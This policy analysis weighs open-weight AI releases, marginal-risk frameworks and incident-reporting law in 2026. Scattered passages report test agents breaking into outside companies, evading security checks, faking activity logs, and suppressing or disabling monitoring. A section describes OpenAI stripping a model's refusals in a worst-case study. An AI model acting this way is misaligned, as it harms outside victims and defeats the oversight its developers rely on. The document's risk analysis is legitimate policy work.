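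More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that the warnings had been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos by all measures, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the Mythos weights had leaked in April. He expected that security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

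"Black October" followed, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, also had a major security incident, though cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before AI could help carry them out.

On October 30, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it and noted that he is not a security expert. He also had doubts about the word "fine", because companies were having to change how they maintain software at considerable expense and the people who respond to attacks were under strain. He took the strain as a sign that the system was working, and considered it very different from a failure of public infrastructure.

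Lambert's critics had complained that nobody predicted a true disaster. The quotation from Wiblin shows that at least one prominent person did, but nothing like that had happened by the end of October. Zvi Mowshowitz, another newsletter writer, had predicted "chaos" if attackers got Mythos, a prediction Lambert considers more reasonable. Some of that chaos arguably occurred in October, mainly for companies that run large digital products.

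But both sides' predictions are hard to test. Nobody said in advance how many break-ins would count as a disaster, and Lambert concedes that he should have explained what he meant by "fine". Two months is also a short trial, because an intruder may stay hidden for longer and criminals need time to build new tools into their operations.

The larger problem is that Lambert's claim was about April, and GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, after selected defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. If the autumn went better than people feared, their head start may be part of the reason. The experience with GLM-5.3 therefore can't show that publishing the weights of Mythos in April would have been harmless. It is at least as consistent with the view that keeping a model closed for a few months gives defenders useful time.

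### How much to blame on open weights

By mid-November, the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

Attackers exploited roughly twice as many flaws as the year before, even though the share they exploited held steady at 1.4%. That share of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025. Attackers may yet exploit more of the recent flaws. The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure how many victims each one had, so the harm could have grown by much more or much less than double.

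The rise in recorded flaws is poor evidence of harm from open weights, because a flaw usually enters the public record when someone reports it so that others can fix it. Defenders used closed models for a good part of this work, including the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners found. Z.ai's models contributed too, with 2,400. Much of the surge may come from defenders finding old mistakes, and many models besides GLM-5.3 improved during 2026.

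Lambert doesn't trace any of the October incidents to GLM-5.3 or another open-weight model. That doesn't rule out their use, because running a private copy leaves no logs with a provider. Attackers can also avoid the cost of hardware. 日本時事新聞 mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud servers. Investigators have some chance of finding the model in such a case because it runs on the victim's account.

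Open weights seem to have made advanced attacks available to more people. Epoch AI's experiment is the best evidence for this, because it used a model anyone can download and a budget that a small criminal group could afford once it had worked out the method. It is unknown how many people have used GLM-5.3 this way. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders.

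Their experiment also shows that defenders' work with closed models can help attackers who use open ones. Each time a Glasswing partner finds a flaw and the software's developers publish a fix, the fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw, which they can follow up with a model like GLM-5.3 before users receive the update. Finding flaws faster is therefore safe only if the fixes also reach users faster.

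Delangue is more optimistic about open models and has argued that the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's investigation supports Papadatos. GLM-5.2 helped the company understand what had happened, but stopping the next attack takes more than a good investigation. But the episode also shows that a defender may need a model whose use no provider can restrict.

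Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would help much, because malicious users could use capable models from elsewhere. Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and Ament and colleagues thought it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack. After each such release, the next model of similar ability adds less risk, but defenders also have less time to prepare.

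Ament and colleagues recommend that software developers keep security fixes private until release, and release them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, while GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack took 12 hours.

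## How marginal-risk frameworks treat the developer's own risk

Marginal risk is the danger that releasing a model adds to what already exists. A new open-weight model adds little if attackers can already get something just as good. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have used marginal risk to judge which models are safe enough to publish. The method works well for questions about hackers and fraudsters, but it is much less useful for the break-ins of summer 2026, because those resulted from security tests that people would have run whether or not anyone published the weights.

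### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues set out the method in February 2024. In many earlier studies, researchers had shown that an open model could help with something harmful but had not checked whether people could already do it another way. For example, a language model may give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but much of that information is also on the internet. To make such comparisons explicit, Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how.

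Their analysis has six steps. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive email for one particular victim, makes a convenient example.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes what the attacker would do and who the attacker is, since a lone fraudster and a government have very different resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Fraudsters sent convincing emails long before they had language models.
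3. List the existing defences. Spam filters catch many of these emails whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The analyst asks whether open models let fraudsters do more damage than they could with their other tools, given the filters they have to get past.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Email providers might build better filters, perhaps with the same open models.
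6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The answer may change if models become cheaper to run or fraudsters adapt faster than the filters.

A marginal-risk comparison needs a baseline, which can be the world as it is or a hypothetical one in which the developer sells access to the same model through an API. An analyst who uses the API baseline has to check how well the provider's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer.

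The misuse cases of 2025 and 2026 show why that warning matters. Hackers used stolen API keys for weeks, and a banned biology platform returned within days. Each such failure makes the closed model riskier, and so reduces the risk that publishing its weights would add.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't weigh the benefits of release against the risks, or account for what society loses when a developer keeps a useful model closed. It also covers only known risks. In early 2024, few analysts would have thought to list the risk that hundreds of agents would attack a company to find out how their own test was scored.

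### Why testing accidents drop out

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase societal risk "by intentional misuse" beyond closed models or older technologies. Both incidents fall outside this definition because nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face, and nobody at Anthropic intended to put a malicious package on PyPI.

Deleting the word "intentional" would not make the method count harm from the developer's tests. The method compares a world in which the developer publishes the weights with one in which it doesn't. The developer builds and tests the model in both, so any harm from the tests cancels out.

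This isn't a mistake. Someone who has to decide whether to publish a finished model should ignore harms that the decision can't affect.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached much the same position in a different way in its 2024 report on open weights. It considered both the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models with potentially dangerous abilities. To count as marginal, a risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technologies such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from models people could already download.

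The agency didn't restrict its definition to deliberate misuse, so an accident could count if open weights made it more likely. But it explicitly excluded risks that arise equally from open and closed models. The risk from a developer's poorly isolated test would normally be one of these.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended that officials collect evidence, watch for specific dangers and keep the option of restricting some models later. It also acknowledged that, under this plan, the evidence for a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was public.

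Testing accidents can help with that difficulty. Mythos 5's behaviour in a test can help a regulator judge what the same model might do on a stranger's computer, while the weights are still private. An accident that cancels out of the calculation as a harm can therefore still be useful in it as evidence, but only if the developer notices and reports it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the marginal-risk approach to its own open-weight models before it published them in August 2025. Most developers had estimated an open model's danger by checking how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the model as released, although an attacker can retrain it. They did the retraining themselves, as an attacker would, and measured the result.

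OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first used the company's own reinforcement learning methods to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of ability.

They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser.

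The study compared the retrained model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. The retrained model scored below o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though usually by a small margin. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

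The hacking results were much weaker. Training barely improved the model, which stayed below o3 throughout. Every model scored zero on five simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a little to biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what the best models could do, and OpenAI released it.

The baselines affected this conclusion. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models the way they retrained gpt-oss, so they underestimated what attackers could already get from those models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

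For most of its biology comparison between gpt-oss and o3, OpenAI used a version of o3 that it had trained not to refuse and that ordinary customers did not have. It treated this version as an upper limit on what an attacker could get out of o3 by bypassing its safeguards or splitting up a harmful request. If the safeguards on the commercial o3 kept attackers below that limit, publishing gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests.

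The study examines what other people might do with the weights and doesn't address first-party risk. At the time, OpenAI tracked three kinds of severe risk, of which self-improvement was the most closely connected with a developer's internal use of its models. The study left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was nowhere near a dangerous level.

Yet the study itself created first-party risk. OpenAI deliberately trained a model to hack, removed its refusals and gave it access to the web. Wallace and colleagues blocked many websites, but they did so to stop the model from looking up the answers. The only hazard of their own work that they discuss is that publishing their method might help an attacker. They addressed it by giving few details and keeping the retrained weights private.

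There is no sign that anything went wrong, and a model that couldn't get through a simple simulated network was unlikely to do much damage to a real one. Repeating the experiment with a model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be far more dangerous. A developer that plans to publish its weights has a good reason to run such an experiment, so a policy of open release may increase the harm from testing.

### The open-weight framework of November 2026

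Z.ai wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and they published it about three months after the GLM-5.3 announcement. The framework applies to the few open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the best models, open or closed.

The two organisations recommend judging a release by where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the damage. They measure ability by what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do after retraining its weights, as Wallace and colleagues did. They think the threshold for treating an ability as dangerous should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can't control who uses open weights or how.

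They also cover accidents, which Kapoor and colleagues left out, as well as deliberate misuse. The two types of accident are fine-tuning that unintentionally weakens safety training and flaws that spread from a base model to the products built on it. Both happen after release and don't involve the developer's own tests.

The framework leaves out loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Z.ai and Concordia AI say they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse than selling access does, which is the same reasoning the NTIA used. They promise to add the subject if the evidence changes. A companion framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab sets limits for loss of control, which makes the omission less serious.

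The list of possible threat sources includes misaligned models and human error, which together describe most of what went wrong in the summer. But the discussion is about how these threats multiply once the weights are public. Z.ai and Concordia AI also call worst-case retraining a necessary step before an open release. Their advice on it is mainly about what to measure, with little on how to contain the retrained model.

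Z.ai has an interest in the rules for releases like its own, and the framework offers the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Anthropic's testers got past that model's safeguards in most attempts. Still, the recommendations would have been demanding if Z.ai had applied them strictly, because under them a developer is supposed to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards.

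### Rules that depend on a rival's behaviour

Closed developers also use marginal risk. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only if it rigorously confirmed that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

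The clause is in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious dangers. OpenAI has since written a second policy to meet legal requirements, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the older policy remains in use alongside the new one.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 paper by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found similar provisions at other companies. Of the thirteen organisations' safety policies it reviewed, at least six referred in some way to a model's risk compared with that of its competitors. Google DeepMind might relax its protection against theft of a model's weights if other publicly available models were about as capable and less secure. Microsoft compared a model's dangerous abilities with those of available tools, including open-weight models.

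Under Meta's test, a model counted as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, the test is very permissive. If two companies each publish a model that can help a terrorist, neither is essential, so neither counts as critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition applies no matter who causes the harm, so a disaster in the company's own tests would count. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that, so OpenAI could loosen a safeguard, expect a few more incidents like it, and still satisfy its condition about severe harm.

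Anthropic has set out how it will use the argument more fully than the others have. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors did, though it later added an exception for cases where rivals had weaker safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it did this because if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

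The policy puts some limits on this reasoning. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When this argument is a major factor in a decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

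Anthropic also has a rule for when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. It will delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and it can't justify going ahead sooner by pointing to a more reckless rival.

Anthropic's policy covers first-party risk more clearly than any of the other documents. The company's regular risk reports must include models it uses only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, through misalignment or by automating research. The policy also recommends monitoring internal use and restricting what employees, including the chief executive, can do.

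Even so, the policy covers catastrophic risks, and uploading a package to PyPI is not a catastrophe. It is also unclear whether a prototype the company was testing for only a few days would count as internally deployed. The policy took effect about two weeks before Anthropic discovered that three of its models had already broken into real systems.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives Anthropic some credit for candour, since a promise the company wouldn't keep is worth little. But it expresses concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That concern seems fair, because Anthropic's argument is easier to copy than the safeguards around it, and few companies have an independent trust that could veto its use.

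### Why a rival's accidents don't excuse your own

The case for following a rival assumes that attackers will use the weaker model. Williams and colleagues think this may hold for some misuse, but only under certain conditions. Attackers must know that the other model exists and can help them. They must be able to switch to it easily, which may be hard if it is a large open model that needs expensive hardware. And they must gain nothing from using the two models together.

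Accidents work differently because a second chatbot that gives dangerous health advice will hurt people in addition to those hurt by the first. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and escaped models might also help each other.

The same reasoning applies to harm from a developer's own tests. A hacker who already has one good model may have little use for another, so the second adds less risk. But the attack on Hugging Face did not reduce the harm to the companies that Claude broke into. Each new developer with a poorly isolated test adds more victims. The argument that a company may relax its safeguards because its rivals already have is therefore weakest for first-party risk.

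### A worked example

Harm from a developer's own tests can be very large and still make no difference to the case for or against publishing the weights. Suppose the tests do 10 units of harm whether or not the developer publishes the weights, while misuse by outsiders does 20 units if the model stays closed and 50 if it is open. Suppose also that open weights let defenders prevent 15 units of harm that they couldn't have prevented with hosted access.

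If the model is closed, the total is 10 + 20 = 30. If it is open, the total is 10 + 50 − 15 = 45. Releasing the weights therefore adds 15 units.

Now suppose the developer's tests are ten times as harmful, at 100 units. The closed total rises from 30 to 120, and the open total from 45 to 135. Closed development is four times as harmful as before, but releasing the weights still adds 15 units.

An incident like the one in July can therefore be very good evidence that a closed developer is dangerous without being evidence about whether it should publish its weights. This holds only if testing does the same amount of harm whether or not the developer publishes them. There are reasons to doubt that, some suggesting that publishing would increase the harm and others that it would reduce it.

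If the weights are public, outsiders may find flaws and so help the developer test more safely. Suppose this cuts the 100 units of testing harm by 20%. The open total falls to 80 + 50 − 15 = 115, which is 5 less than the closed total, so in this case releasing the weights reduces harm.

But some people who download the model will run security tests of their own. If five of them use poorly sealed networks and each causes 4 units of harm, the open total goes back up by 20.

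| Situation | Total if closed | Total if open | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing harm of 10 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Testing harm of 100 | 120 | 135 | 15 |
| Outside scrutiny cuts testing harm by 20% | 120 | 115 | −5 |
| Five careless downloaders also run tests | 120 | 135 | 15 |

A formula makes it easier to see what matters. Let T be the harm from the developer's tests, s the share of it that outside scrutiny prevents, and d the harm from downloaders' tests as a share of T. Then:

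added risk = 15 + T × (d − s)

With T at 100 and no careless downloaders, release is safer only if scrutiny prevents more than 15% of the testing harm. With T at 10, even perfect scrutiny wouldn't make release safer, because there are only 10 units of harm to prevent. Advocates of open weights therefore have some reason to bring up the summer's incidents, which suggest that T is larger than most people thought. But a large T also makes careless downloaders matter more, so it raises the stakes of the disagreement without showing which effect is bigger.

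The formula rests on an assumption that is only partly true: that a model that is more dangerous in its developer's tests is also more dangerous in a downloader's. Mythos 5 would probably be as reckless on a student's network as it was on Irregular's, but hardly any downloader could run tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did.

### Would outside scrutiny make testing safer?

Published weights help independent safety researchers, as Casper and colleagues point out, but nobody has shown that the researchers' work has reduced accidents in a developer's own tests.

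One obstacle is that a developer publishes the weights after training and testing the model, so scrutiny comes too late to prevent harm from those tests. It can only make later tests safer, including tests of later models. Prototypes like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face may never be released.

The weights also contain only part of what an investigator needs. Kapoor and colleagues, who count transparency as a benefit of openness, note that access to a model's weights does not guarantee information about how the developer built it or what harm it has done since. The weights also would not have exposed the failures behind the attack on Hugging Face.

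Open weights could still lead to some useful findings. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its targets were real as it got further into a task. If outside researchers found the same pattern in an open model and learned how to train it away, every developer could use the result, including those with closed models. It is reasonable to expect some benefit of this kind over several years.

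But a 20% reduction from releasing a single model looks optimistic. Z.ai and Concordia AI, who favour open release, concede that the benefits of scrutiny are "not automatic" and depend on whether outsiders have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

### Would downloaders have accidents of their own?

The possibility that people who download a model will use it carelessly has somewhat better support, since even the professional testers at Irregular and the AI Security Institute let models reach real victims.

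People who download a model may also be using one that is less safe than they think. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which standard tests often failed to detect the damage that innocent fine-tuning had done to a model's safety training. Someone could adapt a model to a company's security tools, check that it still worked, and not realise that it had become more likely to attack a third party.

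There are also reasons to think the effect is small. No incident described so far began with a stranger's careless test of a downloaded model. The most capable open models need data-centre hardware, which many people can't afford. Customers can also run careless tests with a hosted model, so only the accidents that wouldn't have happened there count against open weights. Those accidents could still account for a good part of the harm, because a hosted model's classifiers would probably stop most careless tests early.

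The absence of known cases is weak evidence, though, because a downloader's accident might leave no record for anyone to search.

Any harm from worst-case experiments like OpenAI's on gpt-oss also counts against release, to the extent that a developer runs them only because it plans to publish the weights.

The evidence doesn't justify a confident estimate of the effect of either scrutiny or downloaders. The ways downloaders could cause accidents are more direct and better documented than the ways published weights could prevent accidents in a developer's tests. Until someone measures these effects, it is reasonable to treat testing harm as roughly equal for open and closed weights, which is, if anything, probably slightly generous to open weights.

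### Comparing against the wrong thing

Testing harm cancels out because both sides of the comparison assume that the developer trains and tests the model. An analyst could choose a different baseline, such as one in which the developer never runs the tests or waits until it has a better sandbox. Against that baseline, the closed model in the second row of the table adds 120 units, 100 of them from testing.

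Kapoor and colleagues allow for hypothetical baselines, so analysts could apply their steps to this question if they dropped the restriction to intentional misuse. Analysts would also need to count the benefits of building the model, which the six steps omit. But the comparison would at least show where most of the harm comes from. In the example, a developer that halved the harm from its testing would prevent 50 units, more than three times what it could prevent by keeping the weights closed.

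A different problem arises when the closed alternative is unsafe. If testing harm is again 10, but the provider's safeguards are so poor that misuse of the closed model does 45 units of harm instead of 20, the closed total is 55 and the open total is still 45. Publishing the weights then appears to reduce harm by 10, but only because the closed model got worse.

Publishing would be better if those were the only two options, but that wouldn't make the open model safe. The developer could also fix the model's safeguards or release nothing. The NTIA wanted to avoid rules that treated open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives, but added that it isn't wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

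*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. When trains become safer, the next train has to meet a higher standard. By contrast, a clause that lets an AI company relax its safeguards when a rival is careless allows the worst performer to lower the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

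### Small steps that add up

Even an honest comparison with a reasonable baseline can let risk accumulate if developers keep repeating it. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than 5 units of risk to what is already available. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds 4 units, every release passes, but the total risk rises by 40 units.

Several sources, including Bengio and colleagues, warn that individually acceptable increases in risk can compound into a substantial total. Wallace and colleagues add the same caution to their own favourable findings on gpt-oss. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most emphatic. It argues that open-weight releases should never depend on a comparison with earlier open-weight releases, because nobody can take back a release that adds too much risk.

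Z.ai and Concordia AI acknowledge the problem but make it worse in one respect. They suggest the heaviest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. As closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous abilities will move into the lighter category. Their fixed "red lines", which no release may cross, should limit this effect. The companies also tell developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

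A fixed point of comparison would avoid much of this drift. Anthropic uses one for part of its policy on chemical and biological weapons, where it asks what a well-resourced team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023. Under that test, a new model can't look harmless just because last month's model was nearly as dangerous. But restricting the new model may achieve very little if attackers already have last month's model.

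The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, then use marginal risk to judge particular releases within that limit. Better defences, such as software companies fixing flaws faster, could keep total risk down even as models improve.

Williams and colleagues explain that companies prefer to assess marginal risk partly because nobody can estimate the absolute chance of a rare catastrophe with much confidence. Many companies set thresholds for a model's abilities as a substitute for that estimate, without stating how likely or severe the harm would be.

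Harm from a developer's own tests should be easier to measure in absolute terms than most other AI risks, because the developer knows how many tests it ran and has the transcripts. Anthropic has searched its own transcripts for signs of unauthorised access. A developer could report how many test runs reached outside systems, how many caused damage and how long it took to notice. Anyone could then compare those figures from year to year, whether the developer's weights are open or closed.

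## What the law requires for models that are never released

In July 2026, no law clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on a prototype that the company never meant to release. In Europe, the main obstacle to requiring a report was that the prototype had never been on the market. California's law covered unreleased models, but the break-in had not caused the kind of harm that requires a report.

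### The EU AI Act and the market

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning broadly capable models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

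These duties apply only once a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Küsters reads the Act in much the same way in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The Act's text mostly supports this reading. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes at that stage.

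The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so a regulator might argue that OpenAI lost the exemption when the agents reached the internet. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an escape well.

When a company intends to sell a model, the EU's rules can also cover the model's development before launch. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed in full, asks companies to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before launch. Signatories also have to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But a prototype that never becomes a product may not come under the rules at all.

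The prototype might still be covered if OpenAI built it from the same large pre-training run as a model it sells. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one such run as the same model, so the duties could apply to both. Outsiders can't easily check whether the two share a run, because the published findings leave out some details of the prototype's training.

The guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU. A coding model that writes much of a company's commercial software might qualify, but a prototype being tested for hacking ability probably doesn't.

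GPT-5.6 Sol is a much easier case because OpenAI was selling access to it and one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The agents opened five customer datasets and copied four private code repositories, which may not meet that definition.

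The Code sets a shorter deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches (five days) than for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (fifteen days), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The EU report concerned a separate incident in May, when OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI filed it under. A company can evidently report an incident without settling whether it had to, but regulators shouldn't have to depend on companies choosing to do so.

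A European incident report can be quite informative. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it must include the chain of events, the company's response, and an analysis of the root cause with any safeguards that failed, though the company writes that analysis itself.

The five-day deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and made its public announcement on July 21, four days before the deadline would have expired. The warnings that mattered came in May and June, when there was not yet any harm to an outside company that OpenAI could have reported.

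The AI Office also could not fine anyone when the break-in happened. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require safety measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with technical discussions.

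### Open weights under the Act

Publishing weights counts as placing a model on the market, even if the download is free. The Act excuses some open-source developers from paperwork, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators, but not if their model poses systemic risk. The developer of such an open-weight model has the same Article 55 duties as OpenAI has for Sol. According to the European Commission, these include notifying it about the model and ensuring adequate cybersecurity.

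Oddly, a company that publishes a model just above the threshold has to assess its risks and report serious incidents, but on the usual reading of the Act, a company running a much more dangerous prototype in its own data centre has to do neither. The Act's heavy demands on the first company are justified because it can't recall the weights, but the second may also be putting strangers at risk, as OpenAI did.

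### California's definition of an incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, whether or not they release them. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models.

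Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The law defines four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
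2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

The first is particularly strange for a debate about closed weights, because stealing the weights of even the most dangerous model in California doesn't meet the definition if nobody gets hurt.

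Nobody was physically hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it arguably didn't, although they thought the agents might have used deception. They also thought the evaluation exception probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which makes the exception sound broader than it is.

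Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy, since the break-in did little financial damage and was far from a disaster. State officials agreed with the overall conclusion. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

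The detailed reports of August 26 showed that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies and faked parts of their own activity logs, so the case for deception is stronger than it looked in July. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is closer still to the fourth category, though the state would have to decide whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may have filed a report about it without the public knowing, since these reports go only to the state.

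The form, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California would not have learned from these items why staff let OpenAI's June run continue.

Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes how to submit them. This is the part of SB 53 best suited to a prototype, because it applies before an accident happens. But the duty covers "any" assessment and sets no minimum standard for thoroughness. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this sort can encourage a company to do fewer or weaker assessments.

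On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It had opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

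This would clearly include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not agents breaking into OpenAI's own package server, which was the best warning the company had. OpenAI made the request near the end of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, so the same doubts apply. The version of RAISE that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to when she signed it in December 2025 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

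That version takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to cover any of the summer's incidents. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it won't produce more reports if few incidents meet the definition.

### States turn to consumer law

State officials had no specific duty to enforce, so they turned to older laws. On August 3 the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman asking OpenAI to preserve its records. They also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show it had the tests under control (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

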